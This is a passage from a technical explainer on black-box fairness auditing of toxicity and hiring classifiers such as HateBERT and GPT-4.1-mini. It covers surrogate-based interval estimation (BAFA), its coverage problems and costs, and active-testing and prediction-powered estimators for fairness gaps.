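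### The variant with Bayesian optimisation

The plain rule doesn't take into account which earlier queries helped. It can also pick sixteen near-copies of the same comment, since surrogates that disagree about one will probably disagree about all of them. The second version of BAFA addresses both problems with *Bayesian optimisation*, a method that uses earlier results to choose the next experiments when only a few can be run.

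After each round, the auditor credits the texts just queried with equal shares of the reduction in width. If the interval shrank from 0.20 to 0.12 after 16 queries, each text gets 0.005. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts from similar cases and estimates how unsure each prediction is, then learns to predict this credit. It knows each text by its disagreement d(x), its group and its embedding, which is the list of numbers by which a BERT model represents the text. A candidate's score is the predicted credit plus the uncertainty, so unfamiliar kinds of text get a bonus. After rescaling this score to a value a(x) between 0 and 1, the auditor mixes it with the disagreement:

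(1 − ρ) · d(x) + ρ · a(x).

The mixing weight ρ is zero in the first rounds, when there is little to learn from, and then rises to a cap. The group and label weights apply as before. Finally, the auditor fills the batch one text at a time, reducing each candidate's score by 0.2 times its greatest similarity to any text already in the batch.

Equal credit is a crude measure, because one comment may account for the whole effect and the Gaussian process can't identify which. This version performed about as well as plain disagreement, though Hartmann and colleagues had expected it to do better.

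### Why not train a copy of the target?

An alternative that may seem more natural is to train one surrogate to imitate the target and measure the surrogate's AUC gap. Hartmann and colleagues tried this on HateBERT, a BERT model specialised in abusive language, after fine-tuning it to be biased. They made the copy by adjusting about 1% of BERT's parameters to fit the target's scores. The training objective put 80% of its weight on ordering pairs correctly and 20% on matching the scores themselves.

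After a few hundred queries, the copy ranked comments in much the same order as the target. But its AUC gap matched the target's only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. Before that, the copy often had the direction of the gap right but its size badly wrong. Starting from HateBERT instead of plain BERT made little difference. The conditions were favourable because the target was also a BERT model, so a copy of a commercial model might well need more queries.

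As with the parity gap, a copy can match the target well overall and still misestimate the AUC gap, here because its errors in the two groups can add up. Suppose the target's AUC is 0.90 in group A and 0.76 in group B, a gap of 0.14. A copy with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.79 is off by only 0.03 in each group, but its gap is 0.08, little more than half the true one.

In Yan and Zhang's algorithm, the two extreme models must agree with the auditor's current guess at the target, which the auditor checks later. With a language model, the guess would be unreliable until the auditor had used roughly half of a 1,204-query budget on it. BAFA's constraints therefore contain only scores that the target returned. BAFA still uses the imitation model, but only to supply embeddings for the Bayesian variant.

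A surrogate can choose useful queries without imitating the target closely. In the toy round, the target might have scored the toxic comment about group B at 0.2 or 0.9, far from both surrogates' scores, and the query would still have been useful. The surrogates only had to show that the earlier answers did not determine that comment's score.

### How the settings affect the interval

The interval is correct only if training finds the surrogates with the largest and smallest gaps, which is not guaranteed. The problem is non-convex, so training can settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Suppose the gaps in the version space run from 0.05 to 0.20, but training finds only 0.09 and 0.16. A target with a gap of 0.18 would then fall outside the interval, even if it was in the class and matched every answer.

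Training can also stop before the surrogates satisfy all the constraints, which may leave the interval too wide or in the wrong place. Gallego-Posada and colleagues note that adjusting weights and multipliers together works in practice for problems of this kind but can diverge in general min-max problems. Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped update of the multiplier to find the right answer even for the cosine example, which has only one variable.

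Hartmann and colleagues varied the number of training epochs (passes over the training texts) in each optimisation. The error in the table is the average distance between the estimate and the true gap at the end of the audit.

| Selection rule | Epochs | Audits that came within 0.02 of the true gap | Final error | Final half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 3 | 76% | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Bayesian | 6 | 100% | 0.013 | 0.029 |
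| Bayesian | 8 | 100% | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Bayesian | 10 | 91% | 0.014 | 0.070 |
| Disagreement | 3 | 56% | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| Disagreement | 8 | 80% | 0.024 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement | 10 | 88% | 0.025 | 0.092 |

Three epochs were too few, especially for the disagreement rule. Beyond three epochs, more training did not reliably improve the estimate. Hartmann and colleagues chose ten epochs for the toxicity audit and eight for the hiring audit.

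The interval widths are more troubling than the errors. With the Bayesian rule and eight epochs, the average error was more than four times the average half-width, so in at least some of those audits the true gap was outside the interval. With the disagreement rule, the estimates were about as accurate, but the half-width never averaged less than 0.08. An auditor waiting for it to fall to 0.02 would typically have used up the whole budget. The width is supposed to measure the uncertainty that remains after the target's answers, but here it also depended heavily on how long the auditor trained the surrogates, although it varied a lot between runs with the same settings.

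Batch sizes mattered less within a sensible range. Sending 16 texts per round gave a final error of 0.016, against 0.035 for 8 and 0.020 for 32, but the results overlapped considerably. Smaller batches require more rounds of imperfect optimisation, while larger ones make the auditor choose more queries with out-of-date surrogates. The number of texts the optimiser processes at once had a clear effect only when it was very large. The error was 0.016 with 512 texts and 0.087 with 2,056, because large batches leave fewer updates per epoch.

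Even finding the true extremes might not help, because a network with 110 million parameters could probably fit all 1,204 queried scores and still rank most of the other 48,800 comments in almost any order. The true interval would then stretch from nearly −1 to nearly 1, as it does for a model class too flexible to audit. BAFA's intervals are much narrower, probably because a few epochs of training don't get close to those extremes. A pretrained BERT model tends to give similar scores to similar comments, so training it on the target's score for one comment also changes its scores for comments like it. If this explanation is right, the intervals are narrow because of an unstated assumption that the target generalises roughly as BERT does.

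On this account, the surrogate's size should matter less than how it generalises. Hartmann and colleagues replaced BERT with DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and with RoBERTa (125 million). All three models came within 0.02 of the true gap after about 200 to 350 queries, and DistilBERT, the smallest, was the fastest. However, they ran only three audits per model. The models are also closely related and had similar pretraining, so the comparison doesn't test a surrogate that generalises differently.

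## Did the small surrogate work on a commercial model?

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two targets, of which only GPT-4.1-mini was a commercial model. After 250 queries to it, BAFA's estimate of the fairness gap had about half the error of an estimate from random sampling. But its uncertainty intervals usually excluded the true gap, so an auditor could not have relied on them to decide when to stop querying.

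### The two targets

The other target was HateBERT, which Hartmann and colleagues had biased on purpose. They fine-tuned it on social media posts labelled for offensiveness, after randomly flipping some of the labels, far more often for posts about Black people than for posts about white people. The resulting classifier's AUC was about 0.14 higher for comments about white people. The audit pool came from Civil Comments.

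HateBERT has nearly the same architecture as the BERT surrogates. If BAFA's intervals depend on the target model generalising as BERT does, HateBERT is close to the best case for the method.

GPT-4.1-mini is a harder test. OpenAI released it in April 2025 and has not published its architecture, but it generates text and is quite different from BERT. Hartmann and colleagues gave it short biographies from Bias in Bios, a public collection in which each biography has an occupation and a gender label. They prompted it to divide 100 points of confidence among 28 occupations. The points for "professor" served as the score, and the AUC measured how well this score ranked professors above people in the other 27 occupations. They injected no bias here. The natural AUC gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045, presumably depending on which 50,000 biographies were sampled from the collection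 of about 390,000.

### How many queries did BAFA save?

Hartmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times with different random seeds. They then counted how many queries each method used before its average error over the 20 runs first fell below 0.02 or 0.05.

| Method | HateBERT, 0.02 | HateBERT, 0.05 | GPT-4.1-mini, 0.02 | GPT-4.1-mini, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA, disagreement rule | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
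| BAFA, Bayesian rule | 256 | 132 | 356 | 180 |
| Bounds on randomly chosen texts | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Bayesian selection without bounds | 1,204 | 356 | 772 | 100 |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
| Power sampling | 8,436 | 932 | 5,396 | 356 |

Stratified sampling, which draws random texts from each group in proportion to its size, is the baseline to compare with. To reach an error of 0.02, BAFA with the disagreement rule needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on HateBERT and about five times fewer on GPT-4.1-mini. Power sampling did even worse than stratified sampling, but an outside auditor could not use the version defined in the paper's appendix, because it favours texts that the target scores near 0.5 and the auditor only learns those scores by querying the target.

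The 41-fold saving is probably too high. With random sampling, reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.02 should take 6.25 times as many queries. Since an error of 0.05 took 452 queries, an error of 0.02 should take about 2,800, not 5,956, and the saving would be about 20-fold. The 5,956 figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,268 to 7,652. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation gives about 1,300 queries instead of 1,748, and a fourfold saving.

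Most of the queries BAFA saved were due to its estimator, the midpoint between the two extreme surrogates' gaps, rather than to choosing the queries well. Hartmann and colleagues also computed BAFA's bounds from randomly chosen texts, which keeps the estimator but removes the active selection. On GPT-4.1-mini, this version needed 512 queries. Full BAFA saved 1,408 queries compared with stratified sampling, 1,236 (88%) from the estimator and 172 from the selection. On HateBERT, the estimator accounted for 95% of the queries saved. The random version still needed 457 queries there, and active selection cut that number by more than two thirds.

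This weakens the claim that a surrogate only has to rank the candidate texts by how informative they are. Ranking is enough for selecting queries, but the estimator relies on the surrogates' predictions for tens of thousands of texts that the target never scored, so the surrogates have to resemble the target much more closely.

Hartmann and colleagues also measured the average error over the first 1,000 queries to GPT-4.1-mini. It was 0.042 for stratified sampling, 0.042 for the bounds on random texts and 0.025 for full BAFA. By this measure, the bounds improved on stratified sampling only when combined with active selection. The bounds on random texts reached an error of 0.02 sooner than stratified sampling, but they must have had larger errors at the start.

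### The error at different budgets

Counting queries to a target also hides how the methods compare at any given budget. These are the average errors on GPT-4.1-mini:

| Method | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA, disagreement rule | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| BAFA, Bayesian rule | 0.107 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Bayesian selection without bounds | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
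| Stratified sampling | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| Answering "no gap" without any queries | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 to 0.045 |

For the first 100 to 120 queries, BAFA did worse than every alternative. At 100 queries, its average error was more than twice the true gap. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between surrogate and target caused this. They also argue that a small true gap makes the sampling estimates less variable, but this is doubtful. The sampling error of an AUC gap depends on the two AUCs and on the numbers of professors and non-professors sampled, and the gap can be equally small whether both AUCs are low or high.

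I added the "no gap" line to their comparison using only arithmetic. The true gap was at most 0.045, so an auditor who always reported zero would be within 0.05 of it every time.

 

The confidence intervals for stratified sampling show how easy that target was. At a tolerance of 0.05, the interval for the number of queries starts at four, which is just the seed set of one professor and one non-professor of each gender. If GPT-4.1-mini ranks both pairs correctly, both AUCs are 1, the estimated gap is zero, and the audit meets the target. The results for 0.05 on GPT-4.1-mini therefore aren't evidence that any method works. On HateBERT, where the true gap was 0.14, an estimate of zero would have missed both targets.

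The tolerance of 0.02 is more demanding, but the ranking of the methods depends on that exact number. After 250 queries, Bayesian selection without bounds had an error of 0.023 and BAFA had 0.022, which is no real difference. Yet Bayesian selection without bounds took 772 queries to get below 0.02 and BAFA took 340, because both error curves were nearly flat there. After 1,000 queries, the version without bounds had the lower error, 0.012 against 0.018, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. That version uses text embeddings to choose queries but calculates the gap only from the target's answers.

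BAFA's error on GPT-4.1-mini hardly fell between 250 and 1,000 queries, while on HateBERT it halved, from 0.020 to 0.010. We would expect this if the BERT surrogates generalise differently from GPT-4.1-mini, since more queries reduce random error but don't remove systematic error.

It is unclear whether a different surrogate would help. Swapping in DistilBERT raised the average error by less than 5% over three seeds, but DistilBERT is too similar to the original surrogate for this test to answer the question. Hartmann and colleagues propose trying GPT-2, an older open text generator from OpenAI, in future work.

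### Narrow intervals in the wrong place

Someone who already knew the true gap would have stopped after 340 queries. A real auditor has to rely on the uncertainty interval, which is where the two targets differ most. *Coverage* is the share of audit rounds in which the interval contained the true gap.

| Target | Selection rule | Coverage | Mean distance of the true gap outside the interval | Correlation between width and error |
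|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | Disagreement | 95.4% | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| HateBERT | Bayesian | 99.9% | 0.0000 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Disagreement | 33.3% | 0.0095 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Bayesian | 37.0% | 0.0098 | 0.40 |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the interval missed the true gap in about two thirds of the rounds. The mean distances include a zero for every round in which the interval contained the true gap, so they understate the size of the misses. When the interval missed, the true gap was on average 0.014 to 0.016 outside it, or between a third and three quarters of the gap itself.

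Suppose the true gap is 0.04 and the two surrogates have gaps of −0.005 and 0.025. Half the interval's width is 0.015, so an auditor with a tolerance of 0.02 stops and reports the midpoint, 0.01. This estimate is off by 0.03, and the interval includes zero, so the auditor may well conclude that the model treats men and women alike. The stopping rule guarantees an error of at most 0.02 only when the interval contains the true gap.

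Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that when the surrogate and target have different architectures, the interval is "an operational proxy" for uncertainty and does not guarantee coverage. They add that the average violation stayed below their tolerance of 0.02.

Interval width can be a useful proxy for error if wide intervals reliably go with large errors. They did on HateBERT, where width accounted for more than half of the variation in error. On GPT-4.1-mini, it accounted for less than a fifth, and even that may overstate its value because the correlation pools early and late rounds. Width and error both tend to fall as answers accumulate, so they would be correlated even if width could not distinguish a good audit from a bad one with the same number of answers.

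The low coverage also undermines Hartmann and colleagues' suggestion that regulators declare a violation only if the whole interval lies above the legal limit. That rule is cautious if the interval nearly always contains the true gap. With coverage of one third, a regulator following it could declare a violation for a model that complies.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* uses a different stopping rule. After each answer, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap within the regulator's tolerance with how well they fit a gap beyond it. The audit ends when the evidence for one side is strong enough or the budget runs out. Audits of models with gaps close to the tolerance often ended without a verdict. The stopping thresholds have no exact guarantees either, but the evidence consists only of the target's answers, so a mismatched surrogate cannot distort it.

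Architecture alone may not explain the drop in coverage, because the two audits also differed in task, size of gap and type of score. GPT-4.1-mini scored biographies in whole points, so many probably had identical scores. If a professor and a teacher both get 40 points (0.40), the pair counts as half a win in the AUC. A BERT surrogate could score them 0.405 and 0.398, both within the permitted 0.01 of the target's score, and the pair would then count as a full win. Enough such pairs could move the surrogates' AUCs away from the target's even if every score were within 0.01. Hartmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

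### What the experiment measured

The scores from GPT-4.1-mini are confidences that the model generated as text in response to one prompt. They may not match the model's internal probabilities, and different wording or example biographies might give a different gap. The prompt also allowed several biographies per request, so a person's score could depend on the others in the batch. An employer choosing between candidates would probably ask a different question. The audit covered only one occupation, "professor", and the gap there is no guide to the gap for "nurse" or "surgeon".

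Hartmann and colleagues collected all the scores in advance and saved them to a file, from which BAFA drew its answers. This makes the 20 runs comparable, but the target could not change during an audit, so the runs could not reveal any later change in the model. OpenAI promises on its *GPT-4.1 mini* page that dated versions of the model keep performance and behaviour consistent. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found reason to doubt this for the larger GPT-4.1. Facchini asked the model how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the audit a year later with identical prompts and the same dated version. The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The cause is unclear, partly because the 2025 software did not record which model had answered.

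### What are the saved queries worth?

OpenAI charges $0.40 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for GPT-4.1-mini and $1.60 per million output tokens. If each biography takes 1,000 input tokens, including the instructions, and 300 output tokens for the list of 28 scores, one query costs about 0.09 cents. At that rate, the 1,408 queries that BAFA saved would have cost $1.24.

This has to be weighed against the cost of training the surrogates. Hartmann and colleagues used 828 GPU-hours for 196 runs, or about four hours per run. To break even, the auditor would have to rent a GPU for less than 30 cents an hour. Stopping at exactly 340 queries would shorten the run to about an hour and a half and raise the break-even price to almost 80 cents, but the auditor has no reliable way to know when to stop.

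Random sampling would also be faster. At the token limit for OpenAI's lowest paid tier, the 1,748 queries for stratified sampling take about eleven minutes. The auditor could also send all 50,000 biographies for about $44 and calculate the pool's gap exactly, with no surrogate and no interval. At one biography per request, that would take five days on the lowest tier because of a daily cap, and about half an hour on the next tier up.

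Labels can cost far more than queries. BAFA needs a correct label for every text in the pool, whereas an auditor who samples at random within each group needs labels only for the sampled texts. Both case studies used collections that already had labels. For a new collection, the additional 48,000 labels BAFA needs would cost about $480, even at one cent each.

Hartmann and colleagues concede that the computing cost conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with little money. Constrained training takes 60 to 70% of the running time. To reduce this, they suggest doing it less often, starting each round from the previous round's surrogates, and training the two surrogates in parallel.

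Saving queries matters more when the target model is expensive, slow or strictly limits queries. If a GPU-hour costs a dollar, BAFA breaks even at about 0.3 cents per query, and at five cents per query it would save about $65 per audit. It could also help where data protection law limits how many people's records an auditor may send to a company, or where the auditor must fill in an application form by hand for each query. BAFA has less of an advantage in audits of many groups, because it chooses its queries to measure one gap and needs another run for each further comparison, while an auditor can reuse a random sample to measure several gaps.

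### Newer models

GPT-4.1-mini is no longer a current model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026), though developers could still use it through the API then. Nobody appears to have published a replication of BAFA on a model released in 2026. Goyal and colleagues' November 2026 fairness experiment used 1,650 small classifiers with five input features each. Facchini audited 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, but without a surrogate. Facchini instead sent every combination of founder characteristics to each model 25 times, a total of 248,400 API calls.

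## Can the small model choose the test cases without biasing the result?

BAFA's estimate can be systematically wrong because it relies on the surrogates' predictions for texts that the target never scored. *Active testing* uses the surrogate only to decide how likely each input is to be drawn. The auditor draws inputs at random with those probabilities, then reweights the target's answers to correct for the uneven draw, so even a poor surrogate does not bias the result.

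### How the weights remove the bias

Suppose a group has only four comments and the auditor can make only one query. The target would flag comments 1 and 4, so the true flagged share is 0.5. The auditor draws comment i with probability q(i). The estimate is 1/(4·q(i)) if the target flags that comment and zero otherwise.

| Comment | Target's decision | Good surrogate: probability | Estimate if drawn | Poor surrogate: probability | Estimate if drawn |
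|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | pass | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | pass | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | flag | 0.3 | 0.833 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The average estimate is 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.833 = 0.5 with the good surrogate and 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.5 with the poor one. A comment half as likely to be chosen counts twice as much when it is chosen, so the probabilities cancel. Without the weights, the average would be 0.7 with the good surrogate and 0.2 with the poor one.

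The surrogate's quality affects the variance, which is 0.11 with the good surrogate, 0.25 with equal probabilities and 1.0 with the poor surrogate. An auditor with the poor surrogate would report either 0% or an absurd 250%, and only the average over many audits would be right.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, extended this to many draws from a pool, without drawing any input twice. Let z be the result for an input, here 1 if the target flags it and 0 if not, and let N be the size of the pool. At draw m, the auditor can estimate the pool's average as

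(sum of the earlier results)/N + z_m/(N · q_m),

where q_m is the probability that the auditor gave to the input that came up. The first term is exact, because the auditor already has those answers. The second term estimates the contribution of all the remaining inputs. Each of them comes up with probability q and then contributes z/(N·q), so on average it contributes z/N, which is its correct share. This holds for any probabilities above zero, including ones that the auditor changes in response to earlier answers.

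Every draw therefore gives an unbiased estimate, and so does any average of them with weights fixed in advance. Farquhar and colleagues chose the weights so that early and late draws count equally on average. The result is the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE. For M queries it is

The small model can choose the test cases without biasing the estimated average over the pool, provided every remaining case has a nonzero chance of being chosen at each step and the results are weighted to correct for those chances. The weighted estimate is (1/M) · Σ v_m · z_m, with v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1). Here N is the number of cases in the pool, M is the number tested, z_m is the result on the m-th case tested, and q_m is the probability of choosing that case from those remaining.

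If every test case is equally likely to be drawn, every weight is 1 and LURE is the ordinary sample average. With 1,000 queries from a pool of 50,000, the first case drawn gets a weight of 1.98 if its probability was half the uniform probability, and 0.12 if it was ten times the uniform probability.

### Why not send the top-scoring inputs?

BAFA sends the sixteen texts with the highest priority, so the others have no chance of selection in that round, and no weight can correct for that. Farquhar and colleagues show that if some inputs have zero probability of selection in every round, LURE leaves out exactly their contribution to the average. Suppose group A has 25,000 comments and the auditor never draws 5,000 that the surrogate scores as safe. If the target flags 600 of those 5,000, the estimated share of flagged comments is 2.4 percentage points too low on average. Those 600 could well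 be the comments that matter most, since they show a bias that the target has and the surrogate lacks.

An unweighted average of the top-scoring inputs gives a biased result. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) points out that the inputs a model is least certain about tend to be harder than average, so testing only those overstates its error.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two fixes. The auditor can turn the scores into probabilities, or pick the top input most of the time and a random one otherwise. The second is valid but wasteful. If the auditor picks the top input 90% of the time, each of those draws has a probability of about 0.9 and gets a weight close to zero. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the other 10% of the queries, so it is about as precise as a random sample a tenth of the size.

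The surrogate can also fill in the missing answers. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) trains a surrogate on the answers so far, predicts the result for every input in the pool, and averages the predictions. This estimator, ASE, doesn't require the probability of drawing each input, so the auditor can send whichever inputs would improve the surrogate most. ASE can do well with very few queries, but, as with BAFA, any systematic error in the surrogate biases the estimate.

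### How well active testing worked on language models

LURE and ASE both predate active testing of large language models, and retraining a surrogate after every answer would take a lot of computation at that scale. Berrada and colleagues avoided retraining by putting 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and leaving it unchanged for the rest of the test. Their main surrogates were the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and the 4B version of Google's Gemma 3, and the tasks included classifying film reviews, financial news and hate speech.

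With the two Llama surrogates, LURE's squared error was 32% lower than that of random sampling at the median, across four datasets, four targets and budgets of up to 400 labels. The gain is useful but modest, and random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match it. On financial news, even the small Gemma 3 cut the squared error for the 70B target by 40% at 400 labels. ASE mostly did much worse, as expected with a fixed surrogate, because new labels can't change its estimate.

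The results for hate speech, the task closest to content moderation, are less encouraging. For the strongest target, the 70B model with examples in its prompt, using any of the three surrogates to choose 400 test cases to label gave a squared error within 5% of random sampling's, and two of the three had higher error. On the subjectivity dataset, the 7B surrogate's scores had almost no correlation with that target's losses (−0.03), and LURE again did about as well as random sampling.

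A much worse failure occurred on the film reviews, where using the 70B surrogate to test the same 70B target gave a squared error 3.4 times that of random sampling. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest target loss were mislabelled. Both models probably classified the mislabelled reviews confidently and correctly, so these reviews had a low chance of being selected. When one was selected, its wrong label gave it a huge loss and its low selection probability gave it a large weight. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. It had not occurred with the 7B surrogate, perhaps because that model was less confident.

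An auditor who runs the test only once also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues estimated LURE's squared error by resampling the weighted losses, and their approximate 95% intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) add that the resampling has no theoretical guarantee because it ignores the dependence between draws. They derive an interval for the quantity under test, rather than for the size of the error, that is valid in large samples.

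Newer models that write out their answers are harder to test this way. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two versions of LURE on four benchmarks, and neither beat random sampling on any of them. They attribute this to the weights. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target, that question has a low probability of being chosen and gets a large weight if it is.

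Their alternative is to sort the pool by the surrogate's uncertainty:

1. The tester runs the surrogate ten times on each question and measures how much its answers vary.
2. The tester divides the questions into five strata, from the most consistent answers to the least.
3. Strata with less consistent answers get more than their proportional share of the budget.
4. The tester samples at random within each stratum and weights the stratum averages by size.

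The result is unbiased however the questions are divided into strata, and all questions in a stratum carry the same weight, so no single question can dominate its stratum. Stratifying saved 15% to 28% of the labels. For example, with GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate for GPT-5.4, 22 graduate-level science questions gave the same precision as 30 chosen at random.

### From average loss to a fairness gap

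Unlike a fairness audit, these experiments measured average loss rather than a gap between groups, and they treated labels as the scarce resource. Active testing usually runs the target on the whole pool before choosing which inputs to label, but an auditor who could do that would not need to sample the target's answers.

Berrada and colleagues also tested two variants that are closer to an audit. In the first, they chose inputs by the surrogate's own uncertainty, without running the target first, and this still worked well. In the second, the pool already had labels and they wanted to make fewer calls to the target. They drew inputs in proportion to the surrogate's loss on the correct label, which beat random sampling on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

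LURE estimates an average, so to estimate the parity gap, the auditor runs it separately within each group and subtracts one group's estimated flagged share from the other's. Both estimates are unbiased, so their difference is too. For the false positive gap, the auditor does the same using only the harmless comments in each group.

Estimating the AUC gap takes one more step because AUC is an average over pairs. Within each group, the auditor draws toxic and harmless comments separately, compares every toxic comment in the sample with every harmless one, and multiplies each comparison by both comments' weights. The average of these weighted comparisons is an unbiased estimate of the group's AUC as long as the draws from one set do not depend on answers about the other. This condition holds for a fixed surrogate but not for one that the auditor retrains on all the answers.

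The auditor also has to choose the probability of drawing each comment. Kossen and colleagues showed in 2021 that the best way to estimate average loss is to draw inputs in proportion to their expected loss. For estimating the share of comments that the target flags, the formula that Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use gives probabilities proportional to √p, where p is the surrogate's estimate of the chance that the target flags the comment. A comment with p = 0.81 would then be nine times as likely to be drawn as one with p = 0.01. So the surrogate has to predict whether the target will flag a comment, and a general measure of the comment's difficulty won't be enough.

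### Correcting the surrogate's average

LURE uses the surrogate only to choose inputs, yet the auditor can also run it on the entire pool at little cost. *Prediction-powered inference* makes use of those extra predictions. In its simplest form, the auditor queries a random sample and computes

surrogate's average over the whole pool + average of (target − surrogate) over the sample.

Suppose the surrogate flags 12% of all comments about group A. In a random sample of those comments, the target flags 15% and the surrogate 11%, so the estimate for the target is 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%. For group B, the surrogate flags 9% of all comments and both models flag 10% of the sample, so the estimate is 9%. The estimated gap is 7 percentage points, compared with 5 from the sample alone. The two differ because the sample happened to contain too few comments that the surrogate flags about group A and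 too many about group B.

The estimate is unbiased because the second term measures the surrogate's average error, however large it is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses this to construct valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model that makes the predictions.

A bad surrogate can still make the estimate less precise than the plain sample average, because subtracting unrelated numbers adds noise. To fix this, the auditor can use an older technique called *control variates* and multiply the surrogate's scores by a factor λ before using them. With λ = 1 the auditor applies the full correction, and with λ = 0 the auditor ignores the surrogate. The best λ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the surrogate's and the target's scores. The table assumes that both models' scores have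 equal variance, but its last two columns don't depend on that assumption.

| Correlation | Variance left, λ = 1 | Variance left, λ = ½ | Variance left, best λ | Queries that match 1,000 random ones, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 45% | 36% | 360 |
| 0.4 | 120% | 85% | 84% | 840 |
| 0.2 | 160% | 105% | 96% | 960 |

At full strength, the correction helps only if the correlation is above one half. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore adapts the strength, λ, to the quality of the predictions. The auditor can estimate the best λ from the queried sample, which introduces a small bias that vanishes as the sample grows.

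In a fairness audit, a surrogate saves queries only if its scores correlate with the commercial model's scores within each group. If both models flag comments about Muslims more often than comments about Christians, their scores will correlate across the whole pool, even if they disagree completely about which comments to flag within each group.

The surrogate may also track the target better for one group than for the other. With independent samples, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two groups' variances. If the groups contribute equally to the variance before the surrogate is used, and the correlation is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other, the remaining variance is the average of 36% and 84%, or 60%. That is a 40% reduction, compared with 64% if the correlation were 0.8 in both groups. Sending about 60% of the queries to the group with the weaker correlation lowers the remaining variance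 only slightly, to 57.5%.

To match BAFA's roughly fivefold reduction in queries on GPT-4.1-mini, this method would need a correlation of about 0.89 in both groups. The next section examines whether small open models agree with commercial ones that closely. The auditor can measure the correlation on the queried sample, and a low correlation only reduces precision. The surrogate also needs only one pass over the pool, without the repeated training that BAFA requires.

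### Combining the two methods

An auditor can use the surrogate both to set the probability of drawing each test case and to correct the average, but this changes which probabilities are best. After the auditor subtracts the surrogate's prediction p from each answer, the remainder is largest where the prediction is most uncertain. The ideal probability is therefore proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at p = 0.5.

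Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined LURE with a control variate and tested the combined method on four regression and two image-classification datasets. On the image datasets, LURE alone did worse than random sampling because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The combined method, with an estimated λ, did better than both LURE alone and random sampling.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, ran a broader comparison that included two suites of language model benchmarks, with about 2,200 models tested on each. Their surrogate was a statistical model fitted to earlier models' results on the same questions, not a small language model. Their combined method beat random sampling on five of seven datasets, including both language model suites, and lost on the other two at every budget. It beat plain prediction-powered inference, which draws inputs at random, on only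 four of the seven.

Updating the surrogate explains much of the difference. On the three datasets where the combined method lost to plain prediction-powered inference, the first update tended to make the surrogate's predictions worse. When Wu and colleagues stopped updating the surrogate, the combined method won on all three. On three other datasets, including the language model suites, the updates gave the combined method its advantage. An auditor who can't check whether updates help has good reason to start with a random sample and a fixed surrogate.

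Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, applied a related idea to fairness gaps. They audited two medical models, one using health records and the other images, with few confirmed diagnoses but many unlabelled patients. Within each group, they fitted a regression that predicted the diagnosis from the model's score and other patient data, then averaged its predictions over the unlabelled patients. This reduced the variance by about 50% compared with using the labelled patients alone. They designed the regression so that the estimates would converge on the true gap even if the regression's form was wrong. An earlier method without that safeguard could give precise but biased estimates.

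In their audits, the model's predictions were easy to get but diagnoses were scarce. In an audit of a commercial model, the target's decisions would be scarce, and the auditor would predict them from the surrogate's scores. None of these studies used this method to measure a gap between groups in a commercial language model, so the savings are still unknown.

Confidence intervals are least reliable when the outcome is rare. Wu and colleagues tried to estimate the share of fraud in a dataset where only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent. With a budget of 2.5% of the pool, nominal 95% intervals from three methods that used predictions to choose inputs contained the true share only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for random sampling with or without the correction. The initial model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without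 such cases produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. This happened even though their own method gave every transaction at least half the chance of selection it would have had under uniform sampling.

An audit of false positives could run into the same problem. If the target wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless comments about a group, an auditor who tests 2,000 of those comments at random will find about four errors. The auditor may find even fewer if the surrogate scores the wrongly flagged comments as safe. The formula will still produce an interval, so the auditor should check how many flagged comments were used to calculate it.

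## Does a small open model share a large commercial model's biases, and for the same reasons?

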